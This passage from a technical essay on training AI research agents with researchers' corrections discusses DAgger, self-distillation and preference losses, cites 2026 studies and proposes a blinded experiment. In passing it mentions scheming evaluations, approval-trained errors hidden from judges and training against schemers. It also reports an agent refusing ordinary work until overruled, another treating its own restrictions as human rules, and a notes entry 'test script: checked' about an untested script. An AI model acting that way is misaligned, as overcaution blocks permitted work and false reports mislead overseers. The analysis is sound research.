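Researchers who correct an imitator's work on such questions will pass on their own misjudgements. A majority vote won't remove these if the whole field shares them, as when physicists believed in the aether. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, since demonstrations contain the same misjudgements. These misjudgements therefore limit what either method can achieve, but they aren't a reason to prefer demonstrations to corrections.

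Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make mistakes that people don't. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A researcher who would never do that may not think to look for it. They also warn that training on human approval makes a model's work look right to the people judging it, so the errors that remain tend to be ones those people miss.

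Training on corrections should create less of that pressure, because it teaches the imitator to do what the researcher would do and doesn't reward it for persuading her. Some of the effect remains, because she corrects only the mistakes she notices, and the next imitator makes fewer of those. After several rounds, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones she can't see, and her low rate of disagreement will make the imitator look better than it is.

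One proposal in the paper is to take the logs of completed research projects and measure how well AI agents continue them, compared with people. A team could also use these logs to test correctors, by showing several researchers each log up to an early point, asking them what to do next, and comparing their answers with what the project later established. This would show who gives good corrections on questions that have since been answered, but the team would have to assume that the same people also give good corrections on open questions.

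Suppose the imitator finishes the probe project and writes that, since the probe still scores 78% after fine-tuning, developers could use it to catch a future model lying. One researcher deletes the sentence because the test statements were plain facts that the model had no reason to lie about. Another keeps it because they think a probe that still works after fine-tuning is the best tool anyone has. Both decisions can go into the dataset as labels, and no later step of the project will show which was wrong.

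## What the researcher writes as a correction

Take state 34 in the second round of the probe project, where the imitator trusts its 50% score and plans to move to a larger model. Suppose the log also shows that the imitator edited the test script after decision 26 and hasn't since run it on a model with a known score. A researcher labelling this state could answer in at least six ways:

| Form | Her answer at state 34 |
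|---|---|
| Next action | Run the test script on the model from before fine-tuning. |
| Replaced plan | Goal: find out whether the probe survives fine-tuning of this model. Plan: run the script on the version from before fine-tuning. If the score isn't 81%, repair the script and repeat both tests. Try no other model until the original version scores 81% again. |
| Takeover | She makes decisions 34 to 50 herself. |
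| Choice between two plans | B. (Plan A is the imitator's larger model, and plan B is the replaced plan above.) |
| Written diagnosis | Your notes say "test script: checked". The log has no run of the current version on a model with a known score, and a broken script could also give exactly 50%. |
| Stop and start again | Discard everything since decision 27. Rebuild the test, confirm 81% on the original model, then fine-tune again. |

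### What each answer teaches

In DAgger, the researcher labels a state with the next action. This takes one line, and she only has to know what to do now. But the label leaves out what to do with the result. In basic DAgger, no later label covers this, because by state 35 the project has moved to a larger model, so she never gets to say what a score of 50% on the original version would mean.

Sun and colleagues give every correction in *Sci∏vot* as a goal and a plan. A replacement plan covers both outcomes of the test and specifies when the next stage may start. For the broken scorer, only the plan changes. In the cloth project the goal changes too, from mapping the fit of two parameters to finding all six, and the new plan delays the next stage until the fitted values lie inside the search range and agree across starting points. The researcher has to anticipate results to write such a plan.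 Its later steps are the most likely to be wrong, and nobody will find out unless someone carries them out.

If the researcher takes over the project, the imitator can learn how she reacts to each result as it arrives. She needs a working knowledge of the code and the machines as well as the science, and she has to spend the time to make 17 decisions. Once she has repaired the script, the project is back in good order, so most of those decisions are labels for states that her demonstrations already cover.

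Choosing between two plans is the least work for the researcher, because she only has to recognise the better one. Her choice gives at most one bit of information, and the plan she prefers may still be poor. Someone also has to write the plans first. If the imitator writes both, it might offer two plans for using a larger model and none for checking the script.

A diagnosis explains why the imitator's plan is wrong. It requires the closest reading of the record, because the researcher has to find the fault before she can explain it. It leaves the remedy to the imitator, which might accept that the script is untested and then spend a week rewriting it, when a ten-minute run would have shown whether it worked.

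The correction "Stop and start again" teaches the imitator that work already done is no reason to continue. Before writing it, the researcher has to know how much of the project she can still save. It would be a bad label at state 34, where the fine-tuned model can be saved by repairing a script. It would suit the project whose false statements are nearly all longer than its true ones, as long as she also says what to change. Otherwise the imitator may write the same kind of statements again.

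### Copying the move without the judgement

"Run the script on the original model" is the right action at state 34, but the imitator could learn several rules from it. It might learn to rerun the test whenever a score is disappointing, or only when the score is exactly at chance. Or it might learn to distrust any claim in the notes that the log doesn't support. All three rules lead to the same action here, but only the last would help in a later project whose notes include a false claim that duplicates have been removed.

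Enough varied corrections would distinguish these rules, because the first two give wrong answers in other situations. But a researcher who gives corrections at five states per rollout supplies that variety slowly. Sun and colleagues see the same weakness in written rules for agents. An instruction to check a measurement doesn't specify which assumption is wrong or what evidence would show it.

One case shows how a habit of checking first can do harm. The cloth project was meant to measure how the cloth's parameters change with resolution in space and time. The agent refused to start measuring until its predictions had beaten a baseline under a statistical rule. The senior researcher told it to start on five of the nine combinations of resolutions and to use the baseline only to judge the size of the error. An imitator that had learned "check before you continue" would have agreed with the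 agent.

A correct choice can also rest on a bad argument. Claude Opus 5 briefly picked the right plan in the scorer case, partly because it compared scores from two different test formats. When it noticed that the formats differed, it went back to the wrong plan.

Experiments with language models suggest that a diagnosis can teach something a reference answer doesn't. The experiments use *self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem. The teacher is also given extra material, such as the solution, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the labels apply to states the student reached, but no human takes part.

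Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured how much more the teacher's probabilities changed at the student's first error than in sound parts of the same attempt. With a reference solution, the difference for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was close to zero, between -0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations on three sets of logic and mathematics problems. They then gave the teacher a critique, written by GPT-5.2 using the same solution, that quoted each faulty sentence and explained the fault. The difference rose to between 0.75 and 0.99. Tested separately, the quotation did most to locate the error, and the explanation did most to lower the probability of the mistaken words.

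Finding the error was the hard part. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of the failed attempts, while the small model did so in only 18% to 21% on its own work. The researcher at state 34 should therefore quote the line in the notes that misled the imitator and then say what is wrong with it.

She should probably also leave the sound parts of the imitator's plan unchanged. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a complete reference solution with a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students trained with the critique averaged 35.8% on new problems, against 30.6% with the reference solution. The reference solution's wording differs from the student's throughout, so it also pushes the student away from steps it got right. Writing "this step is correct" without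 copying the step did not prevent this. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the best point in training, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Reasons written afterwards

If reasons help, the researcher should record them, but the reasons she writes may not be the ones that led her to make the correction. She may distrust a score of exactly 50% because she has seen dozens of them and most came from bugs. She may think of the argument about the missing run in the log only when she has to enter a reason on the form. If she writes her reason after someone has found the bug, her account will probably be even neater and leave out the doubts she had.

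The nearest evidence on what models learn from such accounts again comes from models. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems, in one version written unaided and in the other written with the solution in view. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the others lowered it to 20.2%.

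The model had used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about nine times per answer when it could see the solution, compared with about 180 times when working unaided. Kim and colleagues conclude that it learned to write as confidently as someone who already knows the answer, which hurt its performance when it didn't know. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the harm came from leaving out the doubts or leaving out the work.

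A researcher can keep hindsight out of a correction by writing her reason before she learns how the decision turned out, and by including her uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure the script is broken, but we could check in ten minutes." Many corrected plans in *Sci∏vot* draw on later findings, which makes them better plans but worse examples of how to think before those findings are available.

A team could also test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. For example, it could show the researcher the same record with a line added to the log showing that the current script scores 81% on the original model. If she still suspects the script, the missing run was not her real reason. The stated reason may still be worth keeping. Even if her suspicion began as a hunch, the imitator benefits from learning to distrust unsupported notes if that leads to good decisions in other projects.

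### Answers the imitator cannot carry out

A correction may call for something the imitator can't do. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes where this leads. A person stacks blocks while a robot learns to imitate her. She succeeds in 95% of trials, in about 3 seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as she does.

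By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though people want it to stack slowly and successfully. Always failing matches what she does in 5% of trials, while always stacking slowly never matches her, because she never takes 10 seconds. Log loss gives the same result. The robot's penalty for her fast successes is huge whatever it does, so it can only reduce the penalty for her failures, which is lowest when it always fails.

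A researcher with years of experience might look at a result and write, "This effect is too large to be real." An imitator without that experience can easily copy the sentence but can't judge the size of the effect, so it may dismiss sound results just as confidently.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, that the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. He sets this up as a game with three players. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the AI being trained, and Eva is a second AI that guesses which of them did the work. Arthur is trained to pass as Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass as Arthur while still always completing the task. Hugh can study what gives him away and change his method. In the block example, he would learn to stack slowly.

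*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion post, describes a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star and the AI can't. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to get past her may waste time chasing stars and get very few points, so the person stops collecting them and scores in other ways. Christiano adds that developers already do something similar without a formal game, by choosing tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

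The researcher could apply this to the effect that looks too large by asking the imitator to repeat the fine-tuning with shuffled labels and compare the two effects. That takes longer than her glance, but the imitator can do it. The check is even simpler in one of the robotics cases in *Sci∏vot*, where a surface hardly responded to large changes in stiffness. The logs of all six runs showed that the surface reached its upper travel limit. An imitator can look for that entry even if it can't judge how far a soft surface should sink.

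No routine check can replace other judgements, such as whether the probe question deserves two months. If the researcher drops every decision she can't turn into steps, the imitator learns from someone who picks only questions whose worth is easy to establish. Christiano says that an agent with only the abilities Hugh and Arthur share may be much weaker than either of them. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, that agent can't move at all.

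The game also requires Eva to tell success from failure, and researchers themselves can't agree on which is which for many alignment questions. Christiano calls the procedure labour-intensive, although he expects people to take part in only a small share of decisions after training. AI assistants could also help Hugh find a method that Arthur can copy. For each answer, a team that tries this with researchers could save both what the researcher would do herself and what she wrote for the imitator. A more capable imitator might be able to use the first version later.

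### Knowledge missing from the record

In the earlier example of the popular dataset, the researcher heard over lunch that many of its labels were wrong. The imitator was able to use the smaller dataset but had no information about when to do so.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that, under the usual training objective, a student whose teacher knows more than it does can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over everything the teacher might have known. Further training can't remove the remaining loss, which equals the amount of information that the teacher's choices carry about the knowledge hidden from the student.

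Suppose the researcher picks the popular dataset in 80% of projects and the smaller one in the other 20%, where she has heard something bad about the popular one. If the records look the same in both cases, the imitator learns to pick the smaller dataset at random 20% of the time. Its choice then matches hers in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of projects, compared with 80% if it always picked the popular one. More corrections of this kind only teach it to guess in the right proportions.

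*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. In its example, an expert knows which of several doors hides the best reward and opens that door straight away. A student without that knowledge learns to open doors at random, although some are poisoned.

The gap can close if the imitator can learn what the expert knew from the project itself. According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), a learner trained on its own runs, with access to the full history, can in the long run match such an expert's average performance. This requires that the history eventually identifies the missing fact and that early mistakes are recoverable. Methods that train only on the expert's runs struggle in the same setting. A bad dataset may well show signs of its flaws, such as test questions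 that every model gets "wrong". Corrections could then teach the imitator to notice those signs and switch datasets. The researcher's own projects would rarely show this, because she avoided the bad dataset from the start.

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) take a similar rule from robotics. Knowledge hidden from the student is safe to teach from if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. They also report a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On an exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra material, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints.

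The teacher's wording can make an even larger difference. In *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), GPT-4o corrected a smaller model in a text game about household tasks. Each correction gave a reason and an action, and the method otherwise followed DAgger. GPT-4o also knew where every object was. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of its instructions, ranging from using this knowledge the least to using it freely. After one round of training, the smaller model succeeded in 73% of games when GPT-4o used the knowledge least, about 91% with the middle version, and only 5% when GPT-4o used it freely.

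The middle teacher used the hidden facts to find a good action and gave a reason the student could have thought of. If a phone was on the desk, this teacher wrote that phones are often on desks, so searching there first saves time. The most open teacher stated the location in its reasons, which the student did not know in a new game.

The researcher can do what the middle teacher did. She could write "check 50 labels by hand before relying on this dataset" instead of "use the smaller dataset". The imitator can follow that advice in projects where nobody has heard any gossip. She could also add the lunch conversation to the record to explain her choice, but then the imitator will need some way to ask people what they have heard when it works by itself.

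### Continuing the imitator's own text

Much of a research project consists of writing, where one decision can run to several pages. Fabien Roger describes a way to correct long answers in *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* (2024), a write-up of ideas by Ryan Greenblatt. Its aim is to stop a model from imitating people well only while the preceding text looks human. The method uses about 1% of the tasks for training:

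1. People answer half of these tasks in full, and the model trains on their answers.
2. The model writes a complete answer to a new task.
3. The team cuts that answer into chunks of k words. After each chunk, and also at the very beginning, a person writes the next chunk as they would have continued.
4. The model trains on the human chunks, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the training tasks run out.

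The team chooses the chunk length, k, by training models to tell AI text from human text and keeping the chunks short enough that those models are never confident. Roger guesses that about 200 words would suit the language models of 2024, though newer models might need a different length. Roger also guesses that collecting all the chunks for a task would cost less than ten times as much as one full human answer. After a reader's comment, Roger added that the method is very close to DAgger.

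A 1,000-word write-up of the probe project, cut into five chunks, gives the researcher five places to continue from. If the second chunk ends with the claim that the probe is robust, she can't delete that claim. She has to continue as if she had just written it and realised it went too far, perhaps by adding that the test covered only plain facts. This gives the imitator an example of retracting a claim partway through a document, which finished papers rarely contain.

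The researcher may have to work out the whole answer to write her 200 words, and the method then discards most of it. If she has already planned the rest, the team could save a short version of that plan as a replaced plan. The method is also harder to use for experiments, because she can continue a text from the words before it, but 200 words of a lab log may include three runs whose results she can't invent.

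### Editing a paused run

The researcher could make several of these corrections at once by editing the project directly. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) presents an open-source tool for this. One AI model writes the plan into a file, and another carries it out. A web page shows every step, file and command live. The user can pause the run, which suspends all calls to the models, and then change the plan, code or data. She can also run commands herself, let the agent continue, or return to an earlier version.

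At state 34, she would replace "repeat on a larger model" with the test on the original version. The tool's record of file changes would preserve both plans and leave the imitator's sound steps in its own words, much as Kara and Ersoy's critic did. It would not preserve her reason unless she typed that too. The record should also mark which changes came from a person, so that nobody mistakes the agent's own restrictions for human rules, as Opus did in the cloth project. Sun and colleagues told the people and models sorting their cases that a note headed "human rule" does not by itself show that a senior researcher made the rule.

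Yang and Weng tested the agent only without human help, so they did not measure how much the editing improves its work. They also say that the user needs enough expertise to spot subtle errors, and that constant monitoring is tiring. Their test tasks took about 20 minutes on average, so in a project lasting weeks, the researcher would need one of the gates described earlier to know when to look.

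The tool can also split a run into branches, so a team could let the imitator's original plan continue alongside hers. At state 34, her branch needs only a few minutes to show whether the script is broken. The imitator's branch needs a new round of fine-tuning on a larger model, and the result would probably be 50% again.

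## Training on the corrections and testing the result

Once the researcher has written her corrections, the training program has to turn them into changes in the imitator's weights. The calculation depends on the form of the correction:

| Correction | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Next action, replaced plan, or stop and start again | Make her text more probable at that state |
| Takeover | Make each of her decisions more probable, and ignore the imitator's earlier ones |
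| Choice between two plans | Make the better plan more probable relative to the other |
| Written diagnosis | Show the model the diagnosis, then train it to respond the same way without it |

### Training on what the researcher wrote

The simplest objective is cross-entropy, which is the log loss from behaviour cloning applied to each token (a word or part of a word). Let x be the whole record up to the end of the correction, and let m_j be 1 if the researcher wrote token j and 0 if she didn't. Training minimises

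L(θ) = −Σ_j m_j log π_θ(x_j | x_1, …, x_{j−1}).

The zeros form a *mask*. The imitator's own notes and code stay in its input as context for her text, but training doesn't make them more probable. Without the mask, the example at state 34 would also train the imitator to write "test script: checked" about a script it hasn't tested.

The mask usually excludes nearly all tokens from the loss. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on records of research agents at work. The training sequences contain about 291 million tokens, of which only 6.2 million, or 2%, count towards the loss. Corrections also vary widely in length. If the program adds up the loss over all tokens, one long takeover will outweigh hundreds of one-line corrections, so a team may want to give each decision equal weight.

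### Training on a choice between plans

Preference training needs two plans for the same state. A widely used version, direct preference optimization, compares the imitator with π_ref, a frozen copy of itself from before this stage of training. With y⁺ for the preferred plan and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( λ [ log π_θ(y⁺|s)/π_ref(y⁺|s) − log π_θ(y⁻|s)/π_ref(y⁻|s) ] ),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and a larger λ keeps the imitator closer to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred plan gains probability relative to the rejected one. The imitator therefore also learns from its own bad plan, which the mask would hide. But the loss can fall while both plans become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and some third plan then takes their place. Adding the cross-entropy loss on the preferred plan guards against this.

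In *FlowPRO* (2026), people produce such pairs while correcting robots. When the operator sees an error, she rewinds the robot to just before the error began, restores the scene using a saved image, and performs that part of the task herself. The robot's attempt becomes the rejected example and hers the preferred one. A research team could similarly restore the project's files to their state at decision 12. The researcher would then supply a label for the split itself, even if she noticed the leak only at decision 18. The plan pairs in *Sci∏vot* would also suit preference training, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work.

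Pairs from several researchers can contradict one another. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven quantum-algorithm researchers each made 15 comparisons between research proposals, and some made opposite choices on the same pair. The team did not change the language model's weights, but fitted a small separate set of weights and rules to each person's choices.

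### Training on a diagnosis

A diagnosis doesn't say what to do next, so the training program has to derive an answer from it. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, do this with a form of self-distillation that they call DistIL, in which the teacher sees someone's comment on the imitator's attempt. Training minimises

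E[ Σ_t −Σ_a π_T(a|s_t) log π_θ(a|s_t) ],

where π_T is the teacher and the states s_t come from the imitator's own rollouts. If the teacher supplies only one answer per state, the program can estimate the inner sum by the negative log probability of that answer, which is ordinary DAgger with cross-entropy. A researcher can therefore also serve as the teacher directly, without saying how likely she was to choose each alternative.

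Several earlier methods of self-distillation minimise the reverse KL divergence instead. This averages the mismatch between student and teacher over the student's choices, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that it can make a student worse even when the teacher is better. Suppose there are three possible next steps at state 34, and give each an invented value:

| | Test the script on the original model (value 1) | Reread the script (0.5) | Move to a larger model (0) | Average value |
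|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator before training | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.35 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Imitator after a small reverse-KL step | 14% | 39% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Imitator after a small cross-entropy step | 16% | 45% | 39% | 0.38 |

The teacher almost never rereads the script, so the reverse-KL step mainly takes probability away from rereading. Much of that probability moves to the larger model, which is the worst choice. The cross-entropy step moves the imitator towards the teacher's probabilities.

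DistIL also makes a decision less probable if the teacher disagrees with much of what follows it. In the first round of the probe project, this could make the random split at decision 12 less probable even if nobody labelled that state. It would also make the harmless decisions around the split less probable, until there were enough rollouts with clean splits to tell which decision mattered. Ten rollouts with five labels each probably wouldn't be enough to tell.

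After five hours of training on science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method. On programming problems, it scored 48.2% with DistIL and 46.7% with SDPO. In all the experiments, the teacher saw the model's own successful answers, the output of running its code, or reference solutions, and no person gave feedback. DistIL's error bound contains the same recoverability term as DAgger's, and the bound shrinks more slowly when the teacher's choices vary in value, as a researcher's often do.

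### Two experiments on coding agents

The best evidence that corrections improve long-running language agents comes from software repair. Lauffer and colleagues tested takeovers, which they call on-policy expert corrections, on the kind of agents whose drift they had measured:

1. A student model starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, a stronger model takes over and finishes. Nobody tells it that another model made the earlier moves.
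3. The program discards runs that fail the bug's unit tests. It also discards runs with the same action three times in a row, or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
4. The student trains only on the stronger model's part of each remaining run.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The stronger model then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The team scored each version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests:

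| Further training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Takeovers and demonstrations, without the mask | 31.8% |
| Takeovers and demonstrations, without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |

With nearly the same number of runs, replacing about a third of the demonstrations with takeovers helped the student resolve 20 more issues. Early experiments also suggested that a mixture worked better than takeovers alone. Training on the student's own steps removed almost all of the benefit, even though every run in the dataset had passed its tests. The repetition filter removed only 3.6% of runs, all of which had also passed, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. With a student of 7 billion parameters, masking its steps made no difference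 and the filter mattered more.

The mask result matters for decisions that a researcher approves, which DAgger also trains on. Lauffer and colleagues unmasked every student step in a successful run, good or bad, so their result doesn't show that training on approved steps is harmful. But it suggests that a team should unmask only the steps a researcher has checked, not every step in a project that turned out well.

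Li and colleagues followed DAgger more closely, mixing teacher and student turns at random while the teacher labelled every state. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The team ran five rounds of 512 tasks and scored the students on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, leaving out the 34 that failed to build.

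| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn and the teacher scores its output. This was the strongest baseline, and mixing student and teacher turns beat it by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 issues. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both methods used the same number of rollouts and training settings. Li and colleagues think the teacher's turns helped by keeping a weak student's early rollouts productive.

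Mixing's lead over cloning is larger but harder to interpret, because cloning used only 684 runs and mixing collected up to 2,560. A separate comparison used the 4B student with matched sample sizes and scored it on 100 of the issues. Cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while mixing reached 26%. Late in training, the cloned student also moved away from the teacher's choices in the states it reached by itself. The student trained on mixed turns stayed about 20% closer to those choices by the team's measure.

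All these student models are small, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of what coding agents can do. Each lead over the strongest baseline is also small, at about 20 issues or fewer. The two teams found the same ordering of methods using different models, tools and training tasks, which is more convincing than either lead alone.

### Where research differs from fixing bugs

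Both teams used a language model as the teacher, which could answer immediately at every state. The students that Li and colleagues trained usually stopped within about 40 turns, so 2,560 rollouts could have produced up to 100,000 labels. A researcher who answers at five states in each of ten rollouts per round writes 150 labels over three rounds.

With so few examples, an imitator could learn the researcher's wording without learning what she was reacting to. Plain fine-tuning on small datasets can also lower a model's performance, as it did on most benchmarks when Agrawal and colleagues tried it with 738 very hard mathematics problems. Mixing corrections with demonstrations, as Lauffer and colleagues did, should reduce this risk. DistIL could also help, because it turns a researcher's short comment into a full set of probabilities over the model's own words.

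Lauffer and colleagues used unit tests to decide which runs to keep. Research has few such tests, and a researcher's verdict on a finished project is a poor substitute. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which proposes training on records of mathematical research by AI agents, points out that a good final result doesn't show which strategies or revisions produced it. It suggests comparing attempts that share a history but lead to different outcomes. A research team could make such comparisons by branching a paused run, which *ResearStudio* allows.

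Li and colleagues' method depends less on tests. When collecting training data, they checked only that a run ended with a submitted patch, and they used the tests to score the finished student. All the labels came from the teacher's judgement, so in principle a researcher could supply them. Lauffer and colleagues also write that their idea could extend to human experts, but neither team tried it.

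Training can teach some research judgements without a test of success. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned small models on records of which research was published and at what tier. In management research, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, their best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of expert gatekeepers. However, the labels already existed in the publication record, and training on them rewards predicting what a field will publish. No similar archive shows what a researcher would do at a given decision in someone else's damaged project.

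### The nearest work on research agents

No 2026 preprint appears to describe a model trained on corrections that researchers made mid-project. A company may have trained one without publishing it.

The largest collection of human research decisions contains demonstrations. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine learning papers. They report that training models on these decisions improved how the models handled new ones. The researchers behind the 599 papers later replaced 12% of their decisions and abandoned another 12%, so the data include people changing course. But these researchers were recovering from their own mistakes, in states an imitator might never reach.

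*ScienceBuddy* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is closer to one that learns from corrections. In its workspace, biomedical researchers give an AI agent requests, read its work and ask for changes. A program turns each conversation into a self-contained task and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. In one real conversation, a researcher planning a study of the gene JAK1 in lung cancer told the agent to look first at how JAK1 relates to treatment outcomes and immune cells, and to leave its regulation and cell interactions for later. The resulting rubric requires the analyses to come in that order.

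The model then attempts the task several times from the beginning, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts with higher rubric scores more likely. In DAgger, a correction labels one state, but here it helps to grade as many whole attempts as the team can run, which makes much more use of each minute of a researcher's time. The disadvantages are that another model usually has to judge whether an attempt meets the criterion, and that a rubric can't include a problem the researcher never noticed. Xue and colleagues avoid treating a researcher's approval as proof that an answer is right.

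In a test of the system with a 4-billion-parameter model, the model's accuracy on questions from biology benchmarks with known answers rose from 42.2% to 73.3% over three cycles. Each cycle first revised the agent's written instructions and then trained the model. In a separate experiment that changed only the instructions, a language model played the researcher by choosing from a fixed list of replies. The real conversations with researchers served as illustrations, so the results don't show that a model can learn research judgement from what researchers tell it.

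A study of feedback on research reports shows another difficulty. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, had three models search the web and write reports on 50 complex questions. A feedback program then told each agent where its research had fallen short, such as a subtopic to investigate further or a kind of source to look for, and the agent wrote the report again. The table gives changes in score, in points out of 100:

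| Model | After reviewing its own report | After one round of feedback | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

The first two columns start from the original report, and the last starts from the report after one round of feedback. The second round helped much less because the agents rewrote the whole report each time and lost things they had got right. GPT-4.1 failed 24% of the criteria it had previously met, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model that improved much in the second round.

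No researcher took part, and the program inferred the gaps from the same expert-written rubric used for scoring, so its advice was better targeted than a researcher's would be. The weights also never changed, so the agents could not carry what they learned from one report over to another question, as an imitator must. An imitator could also suffer a similar loss, because training on the second round's corrections may weaken what it learned in the first. DAgger keeps all the old data partly to prevent this, but a team should still retest the imitator on earlier kinds of project after each round.

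### A fair test

A team could test whether corrections are a better use of researchers' time than demonstrations by training one imitator on twenty demonstrations and making three copies of it. The team would then train one copy on more demonstrations, another on several rounds of corrections, and the third on a mixture of both.

Each copy should get the same number of researcher hours. Correction hours include time spent reading the project record, and demonstration hours include time spent on the project, except for waiting while programs run. Matching the number of runs or labels isn't enough. In the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, for example, a takeover counted as one run even though the expert skipped the opening turns. The same researchers should provide both kinds of data, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between methods. The results should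 list the computing used by the rollouts separately.

The team should also give a fourth copy the same corrections as written notes, without changing its weights. In ScienceBuddy, better instructions alone raised accuracy on validation questions from 31.1% to 51.1%. If the notes work as well as training, the team can skip the training.

The test projects have to be new, with questions that aren't in any training data and answers that haven't been published. Some projects should need no unusual corrections, so that an imitator loses time and marks if it keeps looking for leaks in clean data.

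Judges should compare two finished projects on the same question without knowing which imitator produced which. They should be researchers who supplied none of the training data, and they need to see the code and results as well as the write-up. Someone should first put the reports into a common format and remove any remarks about how the model works. After judging, the judges should guess which method produced each project. If they are often right, the blinding has failed. Each pair needs more than one judge because researchers' tastes differ, as Fan and colleagues found.

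If the true rate at which judges prefer the correction-trained imitator's project is 65%, the team needs about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate is 75%, about 30 pairs are enough. These numbers apply to one set of trained imitators. Training each imitator several times from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to chance in training.

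The other outcome to measure is how often the supervising researcher still has to intervene. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls for principled measures of how well people and coding agents work together, and counting interventions would be a simple one for research. The supervisor shouldn't know which imitator is running, and the team should decide in advance when she looks at the project. The team should log every input, as Safdar and Saadeldin did and as Zhong and colleagues did, but the comparison should count only research judgements, not logins and restarts. If the average falls from five interventions per project to three, and interventions occur independently of one another, about 16 projects per imitator would be enough to detect the change.

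Judging an imitator's projects and counting its supervisor's interventions require separate runs. Interventions improve a project, so a weak imitator whose supervisor intervenes often could produce work as good as a strong imitator's. The judges should therefore see only projects that the imitators ran without help on research decisions.

A low count of interventions can also mean that the supervisor missed mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues ran two six-day projects in which agents did the research and people gave only logistical help, and experts clearly rejected both resulting papers. After each supervised run, a second researcher should therefore search the record for serious errors that nobody corrected, and the team should report the number of those errors next to the count of interventions.

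## What the labelling costs in hours, money and delay

To correct a rollout, a researcher reads the project record, decides what should happen next and writes it down, and a second researcher may then check her answer. A team that wants to give each copy of the imitator the same number of researcher hours has to count all of this time. The team also pays to run the project and has to wait for it before training the next imitator.

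### Pay and reading time

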